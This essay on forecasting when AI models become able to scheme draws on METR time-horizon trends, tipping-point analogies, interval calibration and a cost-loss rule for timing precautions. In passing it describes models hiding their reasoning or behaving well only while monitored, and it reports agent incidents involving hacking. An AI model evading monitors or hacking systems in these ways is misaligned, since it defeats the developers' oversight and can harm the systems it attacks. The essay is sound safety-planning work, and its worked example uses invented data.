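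It is too early to check Kwa and colleagues' forecast for a one-month (167-hour) horizon, which has an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. From 16 hours, the horizon must double 3.4 more times to reach one month. Even if growth had returned to one doubling every 207 days in March 2026, that would happen in early 2028, before the interval starts. From eight hours at the same pace, it would happen in autumn 2028, just inside the interval.

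The trend has continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models did badly on two tests of judgment in METR's newest results, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast that is accurate for coding may therefore be inaccurate for a precursor to scheming, if the precursor is more like these judgment tasks than like coding.

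### Forecasts of the next METR result

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that a METR researcher made in January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, but a month later thought the forecast was much too conservative. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours. The increase from five hours to 12 was more than half of the doublings forecast for the whole year, and it took about a month.

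Claude Opus 4.6 also shows how hard such forecasts are to grade. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. An interval that wide corresponds to a standard error of about one doubling, or four months of progress at the recent pace. When forecasters calculate coverage, they should add this measurement error to the forecast error, or they will mistake noise in the test for error in the trend.

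Before METR published that result, another forecaster estimated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from their scores on other benchmarks. The forecaster combined ten benchmarks into one ability scale and fitted METR's horizons to it for eight recent models. This put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead, largely because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster didn't believe it was that far ahead, and guessed 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

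Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark scores. Adding it made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and a coding benchmark look harder, and the refitted estimates put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, though neither model had changed. One new model reversed the order of two others in a fit of eight models, so a forecaster with six scores on a scheming precursor should expect estimates to move at least as much when a new score is added.

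### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts of automated AI research and explained why, so its record shows what causes such forecasts to change. The forecasts cover research and software ability, not scheming.

The AI Futures Project's new model of December 2025 forecast full coding automation several years later than the project had before. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Faster AI progress may not explain all of the 2026 shift, because Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold, the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs.

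In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they changed the evidence behind them. Because the required horizon and the shape of the trend are both so disputed, they added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how fast the amount above 1 doubles and extend that trend until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder.

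The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

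Their reason was a single new assessment, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate for growth on Anthropic's capability index as 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues published their revision within days and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

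The forecast dates moved several years later and then earlier again within 12 months. Lifland's April 2025 interval of 2025 to 2039 contained his later medians of 2029 and mid-2032. This doesn't confirm the interval, because those medians are only opinions and the milestone changed from a coder to a researcher. Others can score a forecaster's record only if the forecasts keep to the same milestone.

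The project has graded AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025 with numerical predictions about AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, more data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% from the original data, but they thought this was a worse indicator.

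So METR's headline trend was too slow over roughly the same period in which AI 2027 was too fast.

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast of April 2025 did better on the part that can be checked. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and gave a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. That is four doublings in about 13 months, or one every 3.3 months, which is faster than their median but inside their interval. This is only one success, and the measure depends heavily on the statistical method, but the interval was evidently not too wide, even though its upper end was nearly four times its lower end.

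### Good forecasts of the wrong quantity

Naam mainly objects that even accurate forecasts of METR's horizon mislead people about real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

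The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap also comes from whose working time is measured, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. It would also leave the slower growth unexplained, which is harder to attribute to a difference in measurement, although four months is a short period for judging growth.

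For scheming, the equivalent would be a model that does well on precursor tests but much worse against real oversight. A backtest would show that the forecast predicted the test scores accurately, but the forecast would still date the threshold crossing years too early. Evaluators can detect this problem only by running full sabotage simulations alongside the precursor tests and checking whether performance on both improves at the same rate.

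### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute about an event that nobody has observed. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, may have a tipping point beyond which it would collapse and not recover even if earlier conditions returned. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) extrapolated from historical sea-surface temperatures and estimated that the collapse would happen around the middle of this century, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095.

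The method relies on critical slowing down. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover from disturbances more and more slowly, so their fluctuations grow larger and last longer. If recovery slows along a known curve, a forecaster can extend that curve to the date when the system would stop recovering.

Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) varied the assumptions and data sets and got dates from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that the uncertainties were too large to give a date. The 70-year interval had covered only the error within one set of assumptions, but most of the uncertainty came from the choice of assumptions. Similarly, METR's original sensitivity analysis covered only errors around a fixed threshold.

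*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) explains why those assumptions are hard to defend. Studies of this kind assume that collapse happens through a saddle-node bifurcation, in which the stable state meets an unstable one and disappears. In simple ocean models, the present state can lose stability in another way, and recovery then slows along a different curve. Rapid change can also tip the system before it reaches the threshold, and the circulation might collapse in only one region. Forecasters of earthquakes or market crashes can test their methods on past events, but Lohmann calls predicting climate tipping points a "zero-shot" problem and thinks such predictions first need a very strong theoretical basis.

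Scheming is zero-shot in the same sense, because forecasters have no list of earlier crossings to test a method on. The AI forecaster also lacks a way to infer the threshold from the system's own behaviour, as the ocean method does, because precursor scores don't reveal the level at which scheming becomes possible. The AI forecaster does have some advantages, since evaluators can retest models, build harder tests and run simulated attacks, and new models arrive every few months, while ocean forecasters have only one Atlantic to study. The two estimates show that, before publishing an interval, a forecaster should change the assumptions and the data and see how far the date moves. They don't show that every such forecast is off by thousands of years.

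### Widening an interval that is too narrow

If a backtest shows that the intervals miss too often, the simplest remedy is to multiply their width. Suppose a forecaster has ten past forecasts with 80% intervals, and only five contained the result. For each, the forecaster divides the error by half the width of the interval, so a result exactly at the edge gives 1. Sorted, the ten ratios might be

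0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.6

With n past forecasts, the multiplier is the ratio at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the ninth ratio, so the forecaster makes the intervals 1.8 times as wide. If future errors are like past ones, the new intervals will contain the result at least 80% of the time. Statisticians call this conformal prediction.

The rule needs at least four tests for an 80% interval, nine for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. The backtest of the invented models has only three, so it can't give a multiplier, because the rule would have to use the fourth result in a list of three. The success of all three tests doesn't justify making the intervals narrower either.

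The adjustment should apply to the trend, not the threshold, since the tests concern only the trend. If the forecaster used the multiplier of 1.8 from a longer series of similar tests, the invented forecast would change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the line has already crossed | 6% | 8% |
| Probability of a crossing within one year | 39% | 41% |
| Probability of a crossing within three years | 93% | 84% |
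| 90% interval for the crossing date | 1.7 to 5.0 | 1.6 to 7.6 |

Nearly all the change is at the late end. A developer deciding what to do this year would barely notice it.

A multiplier estimated from tests one model ahead is still too small for distant dates if the slope can change. The forecaster should test forecasts at several distances ahead, see how quickly the errors grow, and widen the interval at that rate. Where the series is too short for that, a large miss in a related series can serve as a stress test. METR's headline slope was too low by a factor of about two. If the slope in the invented data were twice as steep from today, the line would cross the threshold at year 2.4, and if it were half as steep, at year 4.3. One miss on software ability is not enough evidence to assign probabilities to those dates for scheming, so the forecaster should report them beside the interval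 as scenarios.

When most misses fall on the same side, the forecaster should shift the centre of the forecast as well as widen its range. The published record doesn't clearly show which way to shift it, since METR's headline trend was too slow and AI 2027 was too fast.

The forecaster should publish the interval from the fit, the widened interval and the multiplier, so that readers can undo the adjustment. The forecaster should also report how many tests the multiplier is based on, how many of them overlapped, and whether the rule was chosen before or after seeing the latest misses, because a rule chosen afterwards can produce almost any width. For the example above, an adequate note would read, "The fit gives years 1.7 to 5.0. We widened this to years 1.6 to 7.6 because five of ten earlier intervals missed. The threshold range is unchanged and untested."

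## Deciding whether the forecast gives enough warning

A developer that starts today and needs a year to put its precautions in place has a 39% chance of being late, because that is the probability that models will cross the threshold by year 2.8. A warning is usable if the chance of being late is still low enough when the work starts. How low depends on what the precautions cost and how much harm they prevent, and weather forecasters have a simple rule for weighing the two.

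### The cost-loss rule

A road crew has to decide whether to grit the roads before it knows whether ice will form. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the standard model of such decisions to Ångström in 1922. In this model, protection costs C whatever the weather, and going without it causes a loss L only if the weather is bad.

| | Bad weather | Good weather |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
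| Don't protect | L | 0 |

If the probability of bad weather is p, going unprotected costs pL on average. Protection is cheaper when C is less than pL, which means when

p > C / L

Thompson (1972) states the same rule in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* and cites Thompson and Brier (1955) for the formal derivation.

Gritting a road protects it the same night, but precautions against scheming take time to prepare and protect only once they are ready. The developer therefore needs the probability that a model able to scheme will exist by the day they are ready, which is also the probability that they come too late. C is the cost of running the precautions for a month from that day, and L is the loss they would prevent in that month if such a model existed. So a warning is usable if, when work on the precautions starts, the probability of a crossing within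 the response time is no higher than C/L.

If the probability is already above C/L, the developer should start at once. At a probability of 39%, the precautions would still be ready before the crossing in 61% of cases.

A model that crosses the threshold is able to scheme, but it causes harm only if it does scheme and nothing stops it, so L has to include the probabilities of both. Suppose the precautions cost $10 million a month, a successful scheme would do $50 billion of damage, and an unprotected model that is able to scheme has a 0.2% chance per month of causing that damage. The expected loss is then $100 million a month, and C/L is 10%. If the precautions would prevent only half the loss, the ratio is 20%. If the monthly chance is 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the ratio is 100% and the precautions at best break even. Nobody knows that chance to within a factor of ten, so a developer should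 work out its decision for several ratios.

Richardson notes that the rule assumes a user who cares only about average cost over many decisions. Thompson also considered users with limited capital, who can't survive a run of bad losses and so try to limit the worst ones. Losing control of an AI system seems closer to Thompson's case, since it might happen only once and leave no later decisions to average over. A government that gives extra weight to the worst outcome would use a larger L and start earlier.

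The rule also needs probabilities that match how often events happen. Forecasters of crossing dates can't correct theirs against past forecasts, as weather forecasters can. METR's time horizon measures software ability, not scheming, but it shows how much poorly calibrated probabilities can matter. Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for a one-month horizon starts in mid-2028, which implies about a 10% chance of an earlier crossing. With a one-year response time and a 10% limit, work would start in mid-2027. But METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in early 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach one month in spring 2027, before the work had begun.

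### When the work had to start

To keep the chance of being late at 10%, the invented developer needed its precautions ready by about year 2.0, when the probability of a crossing reaches 10%. With a response time of one year, it had to start work by about year 1.0, which is 0.8 years before today. The table gives the latest start for other ratios with the same response time.

| C/L | Latest start | Compared with today |
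|---|---|---|
| 1% | Year 0.2 | 1.6 years ago |
| 5% | Year 0.7 | 1.1 years ago |
| 10% | Year 1.0 | 0.8 years ago |
| 20% | Year 1.3 | 0.5 years ago |
| 39% | Year 1.8 | Today |
| 50% | Year 2.06 | 0.3 years from now |

A developer who subtracts a year from the median crossing date gets the last row. That is the right plan only if the precautions cost half as much as the loss they prevent. Richardson lists cost-to-loss ratios that researchers found in real businesses: 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchards, 1–12% for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. A developer with any of these ratios would have had to start by about year 1.1. It is a guess that precautions against scheming have a similar ratio, but a developer who plans from the median is also guessing that the ratio is 50%, perhaps without realising it.

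These start dates apply today's fit in hindsight. At year 1.0 only four of the six models existed, and the line through them put the median crossing at year 3.85, more than nine months later than today's median. But the recommended start hardly differs. The four-model fit gave an 8% chance of a crossing by year 2.0, and a developer with a 10% limit would have started at about year 1.1. The four-model line was flatter, which made an early crossing less likely, but its slope was also more uncertain, which had the opposite effect. The two effects roughly cancelled, partly by luck.

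Thompson's study estimated that better forecasting could save American businesses up to $739 million a year, or about 14% of the weather losses they could protect against. Of this, $322 million would come from telling businesses how uncertain the existing forecasts were, so that each could apply its own ratio. The remaining $417 million would require more accurate forecasts.

### What better information would buy

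A developer that finds a 39% chance of being late too high might try to improve the forecast. The table shows how much each improvement would help if the best estimates of the trend and the threshold stayed the same.

| Improvement | 90% interval for the crossing | Crossing within six months | Crossing within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 to 5.0 | 18% | 39% |
| Six more models with the same release dates | 1.8 to 4.6 | 17% | 38% |
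| Trend known exactly | 1.8 to 4.3 | 16% | 37% |
| Threshold's standard deviation halved | 2.2 to 4.5 | 7% | 33% |
| Threshold known exactly | 2.5 to 4.3 | 1% | 28% |

Doubling the number of models moves the late end of the interval almost five months earlier but barely changes the probabilities for the next year. Halving the threshold's standard deviation, from 1.0 to 0.5 logits, cuts the probability of a crossing within six months by more than half. New models spread over the coming year would improve the slope estimate more than older ones, but the developer would have to wait a year for them.

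A study good enough to halve the standard deviation would typically also move the mean threshold by about 0.9 logits. If the mean rose to a pass rate of 91%, the one-year probability would fall to 6%, and a developer with a 10% limit could put off its precautions. If the mean fell to 65%, the one-year probability would rise to 76%. Averaged over all possible results, the probability stays at 39%. The study is valuable to the developer with a 10% limit because it could change that developer's decision. It almost certainly wouldn't change the decision of a developer with a ratio of 1%.

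Information also takes time to collect. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss rule to this problem. An organiser can cancel Saturday's event on Thursday for a small fee C₂, or wait for Friday's better forecast and perhaps cancel then for a larger fee C₁. Cancelling on Thursday is cheaper on average if

C₂ < p′ · C₁ + (1 − p′) · p̂ · L

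Here p′ is the probability, judged on Thursday, that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to cancel. p̂ is the probability of bad weather given that the organiser goes ahead after seeing Friday's forecast.

Suppose the invented developer can start a year-long programme now for 10 units, or wait six months for the threshold study and then run a rushed programme for 15 units that finishes on the same day. A crossing without the programme would cause a loss of 100 units. There is a 70% chance that the study will lead the developer to act, and if it doesn't, a 6% chance of a crossing by year 2.8. The expected cost of waiting is 0.70 × 15 + 0.30 × 0.06 × 100, or about 12.3 units, which is more than 10, so the developer should start now. If the rushed programme cost only 10 units, waiting would cost 8.8 units and would be better. The two options cost the same if rushing makes the programme about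 17% more expensive.

Some work can't be sped up by spending more. If the programme still takes a year after the study, the chance of being late rises from 39% to 60%.

The developer could shorten the response time instead. Tropical storm forecasts improve as a storm approaches, and *What Is Six Hours Worth?* reports that in some regions where officials need 48 to 72 hours to prepare, each six hours cut from that time can reduce false alarms by more than 10%. In the invented example, cutting the response time from a year to six months lowers the chance of being late from 39% to 18%. Learning the threshold exactly, with no change in its mean, would lower that chance only to 28%.

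### What shortens the warning

The fitted line rises smoothly, but abilities increase only when a new model is finished. B's newest model has a 4.5% chance of being past the threshold. If B's next model comes a year later, at year 2.4, and gains another 1.3 logits, it will pass 75% of the tests and have a 34% chance of being past the threshold. There would be no model in between to give an intermediate score as a warning. If B waits for the 75% score before starting a year of work on precautions, they will be ready at year 3.4 at the earliest, a year after the model is finished. The wait between models can also delay a crossing, but a developer can't count on that.

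Developers also use models internally before releasing them, but the invented line is based on release dates. If internal use starts four months before release, the newest internal models a year from today will be at the level the line gives for models released at year 3.13. That raises the chance of being late from 39% to 53%. If testing the newest model and deciding what to do takes another two months, the chance rises to 60%.

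Using a model internally carries risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company's agents had recently been involved in an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that early evidence suggested an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI concluded that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A threshold crossing can therefore matter during training, and a precaution that isn't ready until the release date may be months late.

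The Astra case is also a rough guide to how long an evaluation takes. OpenAI said on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it was on 1 September, 25 days later. Astra had a perfect score on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Tests for scheming are less established, so evaluating it would probably take longer.

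Some signals appear too late to help, however quickly people notice them. Lohmann simulates a simple system pushed quickly towards a tipping point and finds that the usual statistical warning signs become clear only long after the system has passed the point of no return. This is one reason to be cautious about predicting when an ocean circulation will collapse. A rise in successful sabotage during full simulations could be a similarly late signal of scheming capability, since it may appear only once models already have that capability.

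### Response times in 2026

Developers recognise in their plans that response time matters. Shah and colleagues want Google DeepMind's safety measures to be "anytime", meaning the company could put them in place quickly if it had to, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into existing training methods. They accept that other approaches might offer stronger guarantees but may not be ready in time. They also warn that automated AI research could leave developers very little calendar time to notice a problem and react.

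Events in 2026 give forecasters some durations to use in place of "quickly". *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

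These figures cover only part of OpenAI's response, so although they suggest a response time of weeks, they don't show that a year is far too long. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards against hacking since February, when it released the first model it treated as having "High" ability in that area. Measured from then, the response took about seven months. Some work also remained after the two-week pause. On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

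| Response | Time needed | Chance of being late if it starts today |
|---|---|---|
| Harden and restart training, as OpenAI did in August | About 3 weeks | 7% |
| Build up safeguards over several releases, as OpenAI did from February | About 7 months | 21% |
| The invented developer's programme | 1 year | 39% |

The last column shows the chance, under the invented forecast, that models will have crossed the threshold by the time each response is complete. For a three-week response, this is only slightly higher than the 6% chance that they have already crossed it.

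Precautions against scheming might take longer than precautions against hacking. OpenAI's new monitoring system uses classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every step, then passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A model able to scheme might hide its reasoning or behave well while monitored, which would weaken part of this system. Finding a monitor that still works could require research that takes an unpredictable amount of time.

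A developer that pauses training while it builds its precautions needs less early warning, because its own models don't advance in the meantime. But a pause delays the developer's work, requires that it be able and willing to stop quickly, and does nothing about competitors. A government can't rely on a pause unless it has the power to order one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic acted on a forecast of a crossing date. OpenAI cited an incident and preliminary test results, and Anthropic's pause followed incidents. In both cases the lead time was close to zero, or negative.

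### Two views of a wide distribution

An interval from year 1.7 to year 5.0 means that the crossing may already have happened or may be more than three years away. One could conclude that such a forecast contains almost no information and that developers should act on current scores, testing each new model and taking precautions when the result calls for it. Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about precursors support this view. Current scores are at least measurements, while much of the spread in the crossing date comes from three experts' guesses.

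But acting on current scores still requires guessing which score calls for precautions. It also works only if the developer can respond quickly. A developer that needs three weeks loses almost nothing by waiting for each model's score, while one that needs a year would have a 39% chance of being late even if it started today. The disagreement is therefore largely about response time, which developers can measure by rehearsing their response.

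The width of the interval also matters less than it seems, because the cost-loss rule uses only the probability of a crossing by one date. The three experts' beliefs give one-year probabilities of 80%, 34% and 5%. Under the rule, a developer with a ratio of 3% would start now using any of these probabilities, and one with a ratio of 10% would start now using two of them. The forecast is uninformative only for developers whose ratios are such that the experts' probabilities lead to different decisions, and those developers have the most to gain from a better estimate of the threshold.

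One can also take uncertainty as a reason to act sooner. Shah and colleagues argue that severe harms call for preparation before there is clear evidence of the abilities that could cause them, a problem they call an evidence dilemma. The arithmetic supports acting sooner, up to a point. With a 10% limit and the same median crossing date, the latest start is year 1.4 if the threshold's standard deviation is 0.5 logits, year 1.0 if it is 1.0, and year 0.6 if it is 1.5. The start moves earlier because a wider distribution puts more probability on early crossings, which are the ones that catch a developer unprepared.

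This holds only for dates before the median. If responding takes two years, which runs past the median, widening the threshold's standard deviation from 1.0 to 1.5 logits lowers the chance of being late from 77% to 71%. If more ignorance always justified earlier action, a forecaster could justify any precaution by admitting to knowing less. A wide distribution deserves less weight when nobody has tried to narrow it than when it remains wide after that work has been done.

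Precautions use resources and slow work down. OpenAI said that its monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitors, and that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". Its safeguards will also sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending against hackers. A developer that slows down may fall behind one that doesn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested in August that OpenAI's and Anthropic's different approaches could put them on different release schedules while both prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had just said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, though it later disclosed that it had paused some training.

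False alarms do more harm the earlier a developer acts. Precautions ready at year 2.0 would run for about a year before the median crossing, and there is a 5% chance that they would run for more than three years before anyone needed them. The rule accounts for this harm, because the developer bears C whether or not a crossing happens, but only if C includes delayed research and lost benefits to users as well as the price of monitoring.

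Splitting the response into stages can reduce the disagreement. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* studies a system in which officials take a first action on an early, less reliable forecast and may take a second when a later forecast gives more confidence. Suppose the invented developer spends the first nine months of its year on cheap work, such as designing monitors and rehearsing a pause, and the last three on expensive changes to its training systems. To meet the 10% limit, the cheap work still had to start at year 1.0, but the expensive work could have waited until about two weeks before today. If the cheap work were already finished, starting the expensive work today would leave an 11% chance of being late.

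I think the case for acting early is strongest for the cheap stage, because it shortens every later response and little is lost if the threshold turns out to be high. Justifying an early start on the expensive stage requires better evidence about C/L than anyone seems to have published for scheming.

### What a published forecast should report

A forecaster doesn't know each reader's costs, and Richardson warns that using one arbitrary probability limit can make a forecast much less useful to people whose ratios differ from it. The forecaster should therefore publish probabilities for several dates, with enough detail for others to change the assumptions. The table shows the minimum to publish, with values from the invented forecast.

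| What to report | The invented forecast |
|---|---|
| The test and each model's score, with its error | 40 tasks; standard errors of 0.32 to 0.62 logits |
| What each model's date means | Public release; internal use may start four months earlier |
| The fitted trend | 1.30 logits a year (95% interval 0.51 to 2.09) |
| Results from other reasonable trends | One-year probability of 24% if progress slows, 55% if it speeds up |
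| Effect of leaving out the newest model | Median moves from year 3.06 to 2.78 |
| The threshold range, who set it and what oversight they assumed | Pass rate of 46% to 96%; three experts; current monitoring |
| How trend and threshold errors are related | Assumed independent |
| Probability of a crossing by fixed dates | 6% already, 18% in six months, 39% in one year, 77% in two, 93% in three |
| Record of past forecasts | Three overlapping tests, too few to adjust the interval |
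| Response time, and which precautions it covers | One year; nine months of preparation, three of changes to training |
| Latest start for several cost-loss ratios | Year 0.2 for 1%, year 1.0 for 10%, year 2.06 for 50% |
| Date of the next update | When an evaluator scores the next model |

A summary with room for only one of these rows should include the probabilities by fixed dates. Readers who know their own response time and costs can use those probabilities, but not a median, to work out whether they still have time.
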